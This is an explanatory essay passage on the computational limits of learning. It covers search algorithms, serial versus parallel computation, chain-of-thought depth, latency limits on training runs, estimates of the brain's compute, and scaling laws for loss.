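Levin search, published in 1973, wastes less computation. It applies to problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring a number. The computer runs all programs side by side, gives each program of l bits a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the time, and checks every answer they produce. If the best program has l bits and needs time t to find and check the answer, the search finishes within about 2ˡ × t. The search needs no maximum program length set in advance, and its running time depends on the length of the program that succeeds. If that program takes one second, the search takes up to about twelve days when the program has 20 bits and up to about 35,000 years when it has 40.

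Hutter published an algorithm in 2002 that also handles problems whose answers are hard to check. It looks for proofs that some program p solves the problem within a time t_p(x) on input x. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives its time bound as

5 × t_p(x) + d × (time to compute t_p(x)) + c

where d and c don't depend on the input. For large enough inputs, the algorithm can therefore be only five times slower than the fastest program with such a proof. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* adds that some problems have no fastest algorithm at all, because for every program there is a longer one that is faster.

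Although the factor of five is small, the constant c is at least on the order of 40 × 2^(m+1) for a proof of m bits, or about 10³⁰³ operations for a 1,000-bit proof. An algorithm can therefore be "optimal up to a constant" and still never finish in practice.

### Answers that the data contain but nobody can extract

For some learning problems, no known search method is fast, even when the data contain the answer. In the parity task described earlier, elimination quickly finds the hidden subset of input bits that determines the labels. If one label in ten is wrong at random, about 1,200 examples with 500 input bits each still almost certainly determine the subset. But elimination adds equations together, so their errors accumulate.

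The learner could instead pick 500 examples, hope that all their labels are right, solve the equations and check the result on the other examples. With 50 bits and 50 examples, all the labels are right about once in 194 attempts, so the search is quick. With 500 bits and 500 examples, they are all right about once in 8 × 10²² attempts. Each attempt takes about 500³ operations, so the search needs on the order of 10³¹ operations, far more than any training run so far has used. Better methods exist, but the time taken by every known method grows faster than any fixed power of the number of bits. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible.

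*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous AI researcher, makes a similar point using cryptography and the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest route through a set of cities. A map fully determines that route, but finding it can take an enormous amount of computation. The essay concludes that a learner has to build its inferences step by step and can skip steps only by reusing knowledge it already has. The argument is informal. Its author concedes that hard problems of this kind don't prove a limit on practical learning, and doesn't estimate how many steps it would take to discover something like gravity.

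The travelling salesman example also shows why worst-case hardness may not matter much. Trying every route through 200 cities would take longer than the lifetime of the universe, since there are about 10³⁷² of them. The essay claims that finding an exact solution would take that long, but *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that researchers have solved cases with up to 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Theorems about hardness usually concern an exact answer in the worst case, while users are often happy with a good answer in a typical case. Users can also specialise the method to the data they expect, or change the problem. For example, a warehouse operator can paint lines on the floor so that a robot doesn't need to see as well as a person.

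This reply works when problems have structure that a method can exploit, as maps and warehouses do. It doesn't work for noisy parity or encrypted text, which are hard in typical cases as well as in the worst case. Hardness results therefore rule out a learner that can learn everything quickly, but they give little reason to expect a general limit at human level, since people can't learn to read encrypted text either.

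### Work that has to happen in order

The total number of operations also doesn't determine how long a task takes. If a task needs W operations and its longest chain of dependent operations has length D, then p processors need at least W/p steps and at least D steps. Adding a million numbers takes 999,999 additions, but if the machine adds the numbers in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, the longest chain is only 20 additions. Squaring a number a million times, each time keeping the remainder after division by a large number whose factors are secret, takes a similar number of operations, but as far as anyone knows, the chain is a million long.

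In practice, sequential computation is the limit when faster steps improve the result but more machines don't. Adding machines reduces W/p, the work per machine, but not D, the number of steps that must happen in order. If 5% of a program's running time has to happen in order, no number of machines can make the program more than 20 times faster.

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that this second limit matters for much of machine learning. They call a problem parallel if it can be solved by circuits of majority gates whose width grows at most as a fixed power of the input size N, and whose depth grows at most as a fixed power of log N. They call all other problems inherently serial. For an input of a million items, log N is about 20, so a circuit of depth (log N)² would have about 400 layers, whereas processing the items one at a time would take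 a million steps. They hypothesize that progress in reasoning, decision-making and modelling things that change over time requires more sequential computation, and that adding parallel computation isn't enough.

One example is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. Each cell in the next row depends on the three cells above it, according to a table of eight entries. Rule 110 can imitate any computer, so a general shortcut to its N-th row would be a shortcut for running any program. The same applies to colliding billiard balls, which also work as a computer if the balls and walls are suitably arranged. Predicting either system is a P-complete problem, which means that if it could be solved efficiently in parallel, so could every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most theorists doubt that this is possible, but no one has proved it.

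Liu and colleagues also prove that in some artificial decision problems, even choosing an approximately optimal action is inherently serial. They cite a more practical experiment, in which neural networks learned to control a simulated human body. A network with 8 layers of 256 units did better than one with 4 layers of 4,096 units, although it had roughly a hundredth of the weights.

School mathematics is a less convincing example because a typical problem has fewer than ten steps. A model with dozens of layers has room for that many in a single pass, although it may still fail to learn them. Liu and colleagues point out that a word problem is a network of interdependent calculations, and that evaluating such networks is P-complete, but that result is about networks that grow without limit.

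The researchers acknowledge several limits. Their definitions concern the worst case, so a parallel method may handle most instances in practice, or give a close enough answer. For problems so hard that the total work grows exponentially, that total is the main obstacle, and how much of the work must be done in sequence hardly matters. Memory can also replace sequential work. A program that predicts video can compute the next frame quickly if it keeps track of every object, including hidden ones. If it loses track of an object, it has to replay everything since that object last appeared.

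### How a chain of thought adds sequential steps

Li and colleagues proved that intermediate text lets a transformer do computations that need more sequential steps than its fixed depth allows. In their proof, the transformer simulates a circuit one gate at a time. Each position in the text encodes the next gate's type and which two earlier values it needs. Attention fetches those values, the small network that follows computes the gate's output, and the model writes that output as the next token. Later steps can read this token just as they read the original question, so each new gate gets the transformer's full depth again. With T tokens, the transformer can carry out any circuit of T gates.

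The chain must be longer than about log N tokens to matter, because chains that short are few enough for a parallel circuit to check all at once. Twenty tokens that are each 0 or 1 allow about a million chains, while 1,000 tokens allow 10³⁰¹. Two weaknesses of the proof are that it needs a different set of weights for each input length and that it doesn't show that training would find them.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on several tasks. One task was to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects, where the result depends on the order of the rearrangements. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing one of five positions. With a chain of thought that listed the result after each rearrangement, the models solved the task well.

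A chain of thought also gives the model more to learn from, because the training data contain the intermediate results. As a control, another set of models was trained to predict the same intermediate results without ever writing them down as input for the next step. These models did better than those that saw only final answers, but on the hard tasks they did much worse than those with a chain. The rest of the chain's advantage therefore comes from using the intermediate results in later steps.

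Another of their tasks, repeated squaring, is weaker evidence. It used remainders from division by a prime number, which allows a mathematical shortcut, so a failure without a chain doesn't prove that the task needs one. They also tested next-token prediction by giving the models the correct chain up to each point, so the results don't show how well the models recover from their own mistakes.

Extra steps help only if they pass useful results to later steps. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model wrote dots before answering, one for each token the problem needed, and did no better than when it answered immediately. Diffusion models also take many steps, starting from noise and gradually refining it. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network inside such a model has constant depth, even infinitely many refinement steps don't let it solve inherently serial problems.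 The theorem assumes a well-trained network and an output of fixed size, so it doesn't cover models that refine longer and longer texts.

### One long chain or many short ones

If sequential steps are what count, many short chains of thought shouldn't be able to replace a long one. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Let Me Think!* with a problem about networks of points joined by lines. The model receives a list of the lines in random order, a starting point and two possible destinations, and must identify which destination is connected to the start.

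They proved, under a standard assumption, that one chain is enough if its length grows as a fixed power of the number of points. Many chains of constant length do barely better than chance, even if their number also grows as a fixed power and the majority decides. Counting the votes adds only one parallel step, so the whole procedure still has constant depth.

The argument is clearest for a network of two separate paths of length L, assuming each reasoning step reveals one point's neighbours. L − 1 steps are always enough. A chain of at most (L − 2)/2 steps is right exactly half the time, and taking a vote among many such chains does not improve on this. The assumption that a language model explores a network this way is plausible, but Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that it has no direct theoretical support.

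The experiments used a network with a series of junctions. From each junction, a short path and a long path lead to the next, and a third path is a dead end. Small four-layer transformers were trained on three kinds of reasoning, with the same number of training tokens for each: the shortest path, some path without its detours, or a full search including wrong turns.

With five junctions, the models trained on full searches found a valid route every time. Those trained on paths without detours did so in 11% of cases, and those trained on shortest paths in practically none. The last group couldn't work out where each turn led, so their success rate matched that of random turns, which is 1/(3 × 4^(d−1)) for d junctions. For five junctions that is 1 in 768, so a 95% chance of finding a valid route at least once takes about 2,300 attempts. Each extra junction multiplies the number of attempts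 by four but adds only a fixed amount, on average, to the length of a full search.

Three open models with 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern on a smaller network. They needed roughly 1,000 tokens to score above chance, and majority voting helped little with fewer. Liu and colleagues show data from other researchers in which longer chains also beat majority voting on ordinary mathematics tests, given the same number of tokens.

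Training alone can lengthen the chains. Mirtaheri and colleagues repeatedly retrained a model on its own answers, keeping only those that contained a valid route. On problems with three junctions, its success rate rose from 21% to 92% in four rounds. Its chains grew longer and included backtracking, which the original training data lacked.

The researchers chose a problem that suits sequential search, so these results don't show that a longer chain is always the better use of computation. They note that once chains are long enough, adding more chains helps more than lengthening them for the same amount of computation. A token late in a long chain also takes more computation than an early one, because attention has to cover all the text before it. At 100 tokens per second, a chain of 20,000 tokens takes 200 seconds, while a thousand machines can write a thousand short chains in the time it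 takes to write one.

### How quickly a training run can take its steps

Training updates must run in order, as must the layers within each update, no matter how many chips are used. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated how much these constraints limit a training run of fixed duration.

Larger batches are the obvious way to replace sequential work with parallel work, since they make each gradient more accurate and allow bigger steps. The benefit runs out once the gradient is accurate enough. In a widely used approximation, the progress from one update with a batch of b tokens is

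progress = maximum progress / (1 + b_noise/b)

where b_noise, the noise scale, is the batch size that gives half the maximum. The table follows from the formula.

| Batch size relative to the noise scale | Updates needed, relative to the minimum | Data needed, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

Ten times as many chips can process a batch ten times as large in the same time. With chips added in proportion, raising the batch size from 0.1 to 1 times the critical batch size makes training 5.5 times faster, but raising it from 1 to 10 times makes training only 1.8 times faster. Beyond that point, adding chips hardly helps, and training gets much faster only if each step takes less time.

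The noise scale grows as the model improves, because it takes more examples to detect smaller errors. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that the useful batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, so a million times the compute allows a batch only ten times as large. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, which presents the same analysis, cites a more optimistic fit, in which the batch size is 17.75 × D^0.47 tokens for D training tokens. For the 10 trillion tokens of NVIDIA's 4-bit run, this gives 23 million tokens per batch, nearly four times what NVIDIA used.

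Moving data also takes time. An H100 chip can do about 300 8-bit multiply-add operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory. The matrices it multiplies must be at least about 900 numbers wide and high to keep it busy. Splitting a model among more chips gives each chip smaller pieces, and eventually the chips spend most of their time waiting for data.

Splitting the layers among chips creates another kind of waiting. If N groups of chips each hold some of the layers and the batch passes through in m portions, each group is idle for a share (N − 1)/(N − 1 + m) of the time under the simplest schedule. With 8 groups, that share is 47% for 8 portions and 10% for 64. Better schedules can remove nearly all of this idle time, but they still need enough portions, and therefore a large enough batch.

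Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that in a three-month run, these delays begin to waste a large share of the hardware at around 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI puts the figure at 2 × 10²⁸, about 200 times the 10²⁶ FLOP at the upper end of NVIDIA's range for frontier models. Companies can exceed this scale by paying for chips that are often idle.

At about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, Epoch AI finds a "latency wall" that money can't overcome with the same technology and training method. The calculation assumes 120 layers, each with two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, and a delay of 9 microseconds for communication after each. An update then takes at least 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds. Three months have room for about 1.8 billion such updates, which at 4 million tokens each makes about 7 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible model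 has N parameters, where

N = (training time × batch size) / (80 × layers × delay)

This comes to nearly 400 trillion. By comparison, the 1.7 million updates in NVIDIA's run would take only two hours at 4.3 milliseconds each, so these delays are far from limiting such a run.

Because training compute grows with N², halving the delay or doubling the duration raises the wall by a factor of four. Larger batches or fewer layers have the same effect, provided they don't make learning less efficient. With the more optimistic fit for batch size, hardware use starts to fall at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. The uncertainty about batch size is therefore a factor of about 150, while Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think better connections between chips could add at most a factor of 100.

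Other constraints are likely to limit training runs before latency does. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* treats the latency wall as one of four constraints, along with power, chip production and data. According to The Decoder, a news site, the analysis found that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP could be feasible by 2030, with power and chips as the biggest obstacles. Such a run would use a hundredth of the compute at which training reaches the latency wall.

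The formula for the wall describes training on existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to generate its answers, one token after another. If every update waits for answers of 20,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second, only about 39,000 updates fit in three months, and adding machines only increases the number of answers per update. Engineers can let the generating program continue with slightly outdated weights instead of waiting for each update, but this adds to the mismatch that rounding already causes between the generating and training programs.

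## Checking the limits against the brain

The human brain learns a very wide range of tasks with parts that are slow and imprecise compared with a chip's. A general learner may therefore need neither fast steps nor precise numbers. This argument is an existence proof, since one working example refutes a claim of impossibility even if nobody understands how the example works. Which claims the brain refutes depends on how slow and imprecise its parts are and on how much computation it does in total.

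### Slow parts

The mathematician John von Neumann compared brains with computers in *The Computer and the Brain*, published in 1958, after his death. He put a neuron's recovery time between pulses at about a hundredth of a second. The vacuum tubes and transistors of his day were 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Nerves signal the strength of a stimulus by the frequency of their pulses, usually 50 to 200 per second. He thought this gave a precision of two or three decimal digits, compared with ten or twelve in the computers of the time.

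He also explained why computers needed so many digits. Random rounding errors mostly cancel, so after N operations the total error is only about √N times a single one. But later operations can amplify earlier errors. If each step enlarges the error by 5%, 425 steps enlarge it a billionfold, which turns a 12-digit calculation into a 3-digit one. If the brain starts with three digits, it loses all of them after 142 such steps. Von Neumann concluded that the brain must use much shorter chains of operations and do far more operations in parallel. Its signals are less precise than a computer's but more reliable, because losing one pulse out of a hundred changes the message by only 1%. Istrail and Marcus count his 1956 paper on building reliable organisms from unreliable components as part of the same unfinished research programme.

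In 1982, the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used the slowness of neurons to rule out theories of how people think. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds per step, so the brain has time for about a hundred steps in a row. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987) call this limit the hundred-step rule in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*. The best AI programs of the 1980s needed millions of steps and were less general. Neurons also have little time to send each other information. A neuron that fires at up to 100 spikes per second sends between zero and ten spikes in a tenth of a second, which is 3.5 bits if only the number of spikes matters. Feldman and colleagues therefore placed most of the information in the connections between neurons.

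The philosophy department of the University of Hong Kong has published two objections to the rule: the number of steps depends on how much counts as one step, and conventional programs can also run in parallel. Neuroscience supports the first objection. Panzeri and Rolls (2001) report in *Speed of retrieval in multilayer networks* that a group of neurons with feedback connections can retrieve a stored pattern in 10 to 30 milliseconds. If one retrieval counts as one step, only 17 to 50 steps fit into half a second, but each step involves many neurons.

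The rule also applies only to quick responses. At 10 milliseconds per step, the brain can take 360,000 steps in an hour and about 95 billion in 30 years. NVIDIA's 4-bit training run made 1.7 million updates in sequence. Even if each update contained a thousand operations that had to run one after another, that would be only 1.7 billion steps. The brain is therefore good evidence that a general learner can work with slow steps, but not that it can learn in a small number of them.

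### Imprecise parts

In 2015, Thomas Bartol and colleagues made the best-known measurement of synaptic precision. They reconstructed a small piece of rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, from electron-microscope images. Sometimes a neuron forms two synapses (junctions) with the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses have had the same history of activity, so they should be equally strong, and any difference in their size indicates the error in setting their strength. The differences were small enough to distinguish about 26 sizes, or 4.7 bits. In 2024, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues analysed such measurements with information theory and found 24 sizes and 4.1 to 4.6 bits.

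Carlsmith's (2020) report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, lists other estimates, most between a fraction of a bit and 5 bits per synapse. He guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough to model synapses. The measured values are close to the 4.5 bits per number of NVIDIA's 4-bit training format, but they describe a synapse's strength at one moment. Synapses may also store a more precise value in chemical states that don't affect their size, much as an artificial network keeps an FP32 master copy of its weights. If they do, 5 bits understates the precision that learning needs.

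The brain can recover precision by averaging. Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018), an essay by the neurobiologist Liqun Luo, puts the precision of a single neuron's signal at 1 in 100 at best. The average of n independent signals with error σ has an error of σ/√n, so 100 neurons together reach 1 in 1,000. The word "independent" matters. If the errors of any two neurons have a correlation of ρ, the error of the average is

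σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Because averaging removes random errors but not shared ones, 100 neurons with ρ = 0.1 reach a precision of only about 1 in 300, and even a million reach only 1 in 316.

### Why imprecise parts can be cheap

An analog machine represents a number by a physical quantity, such as the amount of charge that crosses a cell membrane. Addition takes almost no work, because currents that meet on a wire add up. But if N charged particles represent the number, their count varies randomly by about √N. The relative error is therefore about 1/√N, so each extra bit of precision requires four times as many particles. A digital machine uses a separate wire for each bit and restores each signal to a clean 0 or 1 at every step. Multiplying two b-bit numbers digitally takes roughly b² small circuits, one for each pair of bits.

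| Precision | Analog: particles | Digital: one-bit circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 16 | 4 |
| 4 bits | 256 | 16 |
| 8 bits | 65,536 | 64 |
| 12 bits | 16.8 million | 144 |

A digital circuit consists of many transistors, each of which moves many electrons when it switches, so an analog circuit uses less energy at low precision, though it uses more at high precision. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay by Jacob Cannell, estimates that the crossover is near 8 bits, where an analog multiplication takes about 100,000 particles.

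In 1998 the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar argued that the most efficient machine mixes analog and digital computation. It spreads each number over many wires of moderate precision and restores the signals from time to time, before noise builds up. By the rule above, one wire with 8 bits takes 65,536 particles, while four wires with 2 bits each, used like the digits of a number, take 64 in total. The reduction is smaller in practice because every wire needs a fixed amount of resources and the machine has to pass carries between digits, so the best precision per wire is somewhere in between. Neurons seem to fit this description. Their receiving branches add together up to thousands of inputs in analog form, and the cell then either fires a standard spike or doesn't.

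Low speed also saves energy. The brain uses 10 watts, and its parts switch up to a thousand times per second. Cannell estimates that a device built the same way but switching a million times per second would use about 10 kilowatts and need cooling like a modern chip's. On this view, neurons are slow because the brain has to run an enormous number of synapses on little power. A learner with more power available might still benefit from speed.

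### Operations per second

Researchers usually estimate the brain's total speed by multiplying the number of synapses by the average firing rate and by the number of operations that one spike at one synapse counts as. Carlsmith uses an estimate of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. The firing rate is harder to establish because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. One estimate suggests that more than 90% of neurons in the visual cortex of cats may fire so rarely that recordings miss them.

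Carlsmith therefore gives most weight to evidence about energy use. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and that the true average in the cortex is about 0.16. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spike per second, whereas many earlier estimates assumed about 100. The result then depends on how much computation each spike represents.

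| Assumption | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Each spike at a synapse is one addition | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ |
| Each spike is worth 40 operations | 4 × 10¹⁴ to 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Every synapse needs one operation per millisecond, with or without a spike | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |

The 40 operations come from a later book by Sarpeshkar, who includes in his count how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith finds it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second are enough to match the brain, including its learning. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ are enough, and less than 10% likely that the task requires more than 10²¹.

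A different method is to scale up from a part of the brain whose function engineers can imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer needs 10⁹ calculations per second to do what the retina does, and he scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight, partly because the retina may not be typical of the brain.

*Brain Efficiency* estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second, assuming about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses that are each active once every two seconds, with one to ten low-precision operations per event. Cannell criticises Carlsmith's range as needlessly wide and argues that energy rules out the upper end. If an 8-bit multiplication uses 100,000 particles at 0.1 electronvolts each, 10 watts would power about 6 × 10¹⁵ multiplications per second. That is a useful upper limit for a brain that works by 8-bit analog multiplication,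 though most synapses are less precise and therefore use less energy. The narrow range also depends on counting each synaptic event as ten operations or fewer, and neuroscientists disagree about that count.

### A lifetime compared with a training run

A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations per second does about 10²⁴ in thirty years (about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds). Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or roughly 500 times as many. The ratio depends heavily on the assumed speed of the brain.

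| Brain's operations per second | Operations in 30 years | Grok 4's training compute relative to that |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 times |
| 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | 5,000 times |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 times |
| 10¹⁸ | 10²⁷ | half |

If the middle of the table is right, the simplest explanation is that present algorithms learn inefficiently. The inefficiency seems to lie more in how much data they need than in how much computation they do on each piece of it. Someone who took in five words per second for 64 years without a break would reach 10 billion words, while NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter and token, that model performed about 7 × 10¹⁰ operations on each token. A brain at 10¹⁵ operations per second performs 2 × 10¹⁴ for each word it hears at that pace, nearly 3,000 times as many,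 though much of that goes to sight, movement and other tasks. An algorithm that did more computation on each word might therefore need less text without needing much less computation overall. Cannell's example is EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games at human level from two hours of play but evaluated a huge number of imagined positions to do so.

The comparison also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain's wiring and learning rules over hundreds of millions of years. The genome a child inherits has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, while 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses at 5 bits each hold 10¹⁵ bits. The genome is therefore too small to specify most synapses individually, but it can specify a good learning rule and starting layout. These may be short to write down and still have taken an enormous search to find. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how large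 that search was. Grok 4's figure likewise leaves out the earlier experiments that led to its design.

The two learners also learned different things. Carlsmith's estimates are for matching one typical brain, and no single person knows as many subjects and languages as a large language model. But a model trained mainly on text hasn't learned to control a body or find its way around a city. Because their skills differ so much, the ratio of 500 doesn't mean that one learner is 500 times as efficient as the other.

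### Objections to the existence proof

A synaptic event may amount to less computation than a multiplication, since a spike is all or nothing and the receiving cell only has to add the synapse's weight. It may also amount to much more. The inventor Ray Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per event in one estimate, to cover interactions between inputs on the same branch. Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought that simple models could summarise or omit the changes in a synapse over time, while others were less willing to simplify. A complete simulation of a small animal would help to settle this, but none existed by 2020. Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but by 2020 no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

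The brain's raw rate also doesn't measure how efficiently the brain uses its operations. If 100 neurons carry the same signal to cancel noise, they do 100 operations where a precise machine needs one. If a person takes a minute to multiply two five-digit numbers, their brain does 6 × 10¹⁶ operations in that time, but the problem requires only 25 single-digit multiplications and some additions. Carlsmith compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough but not the minimum needed. For vision, Cannell argues that the brain's circuits are close to the best possible. If he is right, the minimum rate for such tasks may not be far below the brain's own.

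The brain's example also doesn't show that present algorithms can work within the same limits. Nobody knows the brain's learning rule, and gradient descent fails under some kinds of rounding that the brain may avoid or tolerate. The hardware differs too. A neuron connects to thousands of others, and each synapse both stores a weight and computes with it, so the brain doesn't have to fetch its weights from elsewhere. According to *Brain Efficiency*, a single graphics chip from 2021 could do as many operations per second as a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory. Reading 10¹⁵ bits of weights from a chip's external memory a hundred times per second would take about 300 kilowatts, compared with the brain's 10 watts. An algorithm copied from the brain could therefore need little precision or speed and still run badly on existing machines, because moving the data would be the bottleneck.

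## Measuring what more computation buys

The brain suggests how much computation is enough for a general learner, but not how much a present-day algorithm improves on a faster machine. Researchers measure that improvement directly by keeping the method the same and changing the amount of computation. There is also historical evidence, since some methods existed for decades before machines were fast enough to run them well.

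### Methods that had to wait for faster machines

Neural networks are the best-known case. Frank Rosenblatt, who built the first ones, wrote in 1960 that adding connections soon overburdens an ordinary computer. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) traces this problem over the next five decades. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that Rosenblatt's networks couldn't learn even the XOR function, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They mentioned that more layers would solve this, but computers were too weak for researchers to make much use of the idea. By 2009 hardware was about 50,000 times faster, but neural networks were still too slow for large applications. Graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations in parallel, at first made them 5 to 15 times faster, and by 2012 more than 35 times.

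In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues tested whether slow computers had limited neural networks. They trained plain networks with back-propagation, a method of computing gradients that dates from the 1970s and 1980s. A graphics card ran back-propagation 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. Their largest network, with 12 million weights, took 115 hours to train and would have taken more than six months without the card. It misread 35 of the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The previous records were 39 and 40 errors, both from more complicated methods.

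A lead of four images could be luck, especially since the researchers trained five networks. But a simple old method had at least caught up with the elaborate new ones once it ran on a fast enough machine. It also helped that the program slightly stretched and rotated all 60,000 training images before each pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Other researchers had used this technique on smaller networks in 2003.

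AlexNet did something similar with photographs in 2012. It trained for five to six days on two graphics processors, using 1.2 million images in a thousand classes, and won ImageNet, an annual image-recognition competition. Its designers expected that faster chips and larger datasets would be enough to improve it further. The competition had only started in 2010, so a large labelled dataset had arrived at about the same time as fast chips. Slow machines had clearly held neural networks back, but so had the lack of such datasets.

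From 2012 to 2019, the compute used by leading systems grew about tenfold a year, much faster than chips improved. Most of the growth came from running more chips for longer. NoisyStudent, the best image classifier of 2019, trained for six days on about 1,000 of Google's AI chips.

### Playing strength

Games allow more exact measurements. The Elo system gives each player a rating, and if one player is rated d points above another, its expected score is

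1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. The networks learned with AlphaZero, an algorithm that improves by playing against itself. They had between one and eight layers, and the boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. At every board size, the best achievable rating rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, without sudden jumps, until play was perfect. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports that ratings rose in the same way, up to optimal play, in Connect Four and Pentago.

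The record for chess and Go is longer but less tidy. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected the ratings and computing power of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and 104 results for Go programs since 1990. The table gives the paper's slopes and the expected scores calculated from them with the Elo formula.

| Game | Compute that varies | Elo points per tenfold increase | Expected score with 2 times the compute | With 10 times |
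|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Training | 500 | 70% | 95% |
| Chess | Speed during play | 242 | 60% | 80% |
| Go | Speed during play | 246 | 60% | 80% |

Jones rounds the 70% for Hex to two-thirds and points out that a very simple game gives the same figure. In that game, each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins, so a player with twice its opponent's compute wins two games out of three. Jones treats this match as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games, and the slopes for chess and Go are clearly lower.

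Thompson, Ge and Manso stress that steady gains take exponentially more compute. They find the same in weather forecasting, where ten times the computing power cuts the error of a three-day temperature forecast by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. But how poor the returns look depends on the scale used to measure performance. In chess, their data also imply that the odds of winning rather than losing grow roughly with the 0.6th power of compute, so ten times the compute multiplies those odds by about four.

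### The scaling law for loss

For language models, researchers usually measure loss. Some of it can never go away, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is called reducible loss, and it falls as a power of the training compute C:

loss − E = k × C^(−b)

E is the floor, and k and b are constants. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, an 11% reduction. A thousand times the compute reduces it by 29%, and halving the reducible loss takes about a million times the compute.

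This law follows from the formula that Kumar and colleagues adapted for precision, with its separate terms for parameters N and training tokens D. Training compute is about 6 × N × D. If an engineer splits each budget between N and D in the best way, the exponent is

b = αβ / (α + β)

where α and β are the exponents of the two terms. In the fit by Kumar and colleagues, both are close to 0.5, so b is about 0.25. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, use an older and better-known fit called Chinchilla, in which halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute. That corresponds to a b of 0.15.

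The exponents differ partly because researchers set the floor at different levels. If a third of the loss is reducible and b is 0.15, the total loss falls with an exponent of 0.05. A small exponent for total loss and a larger one for reducible loss can therefore describe the same models.

### Deep learning compared with its theoretical minimum

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson and colleagues asked whether deep learning uses more compute than it has to. In statistical theory, the typical error of an estimate shrinks at best in proportion to 1/√n for n data points, so halving the error takes four times the data. If the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the data, it quadruples too. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it rises by a factor of 16, the fourth power of the twofold improvement.

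They then searched 1,058 papers for the compute and error rates of published systems. On ImageNet, compute had grown with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error took around 500 times the compute. The 95% range is wide, from the 7th to the 14th power. For recognising names in text, finding objects in pictures and translating, a rougher measure of compute gave something like the 50th power.

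The table puts these results beside the exponents for loss.

| Source of the exponent | b | Error or loss removed by 10 times the compute | By 1,000 times | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 0.05 | 11% | 29% | 1,000,000 times |
| ImageNet error, Thompson and colleagues | 0.11 | 22% | 53% | 500 times |
| Language-model loss, Fogelson and colleagues | 0.15 | 30% | 65% | 90 times |
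| Theoretical minimum, Thompson and colleagues | 0.25 | 44% | 82% | 16 times |

The gap between the fourth and the ninth power suggests that better algorithms could save a great deal of compute, but it doesn't measure how much, because the theory concerns the error of a numerical estimate and the ImageNet figure concerns the share of images misclassified. Each ImageNet data point also comes from a different system, whereas a scaling law is measured using the same method throughout.

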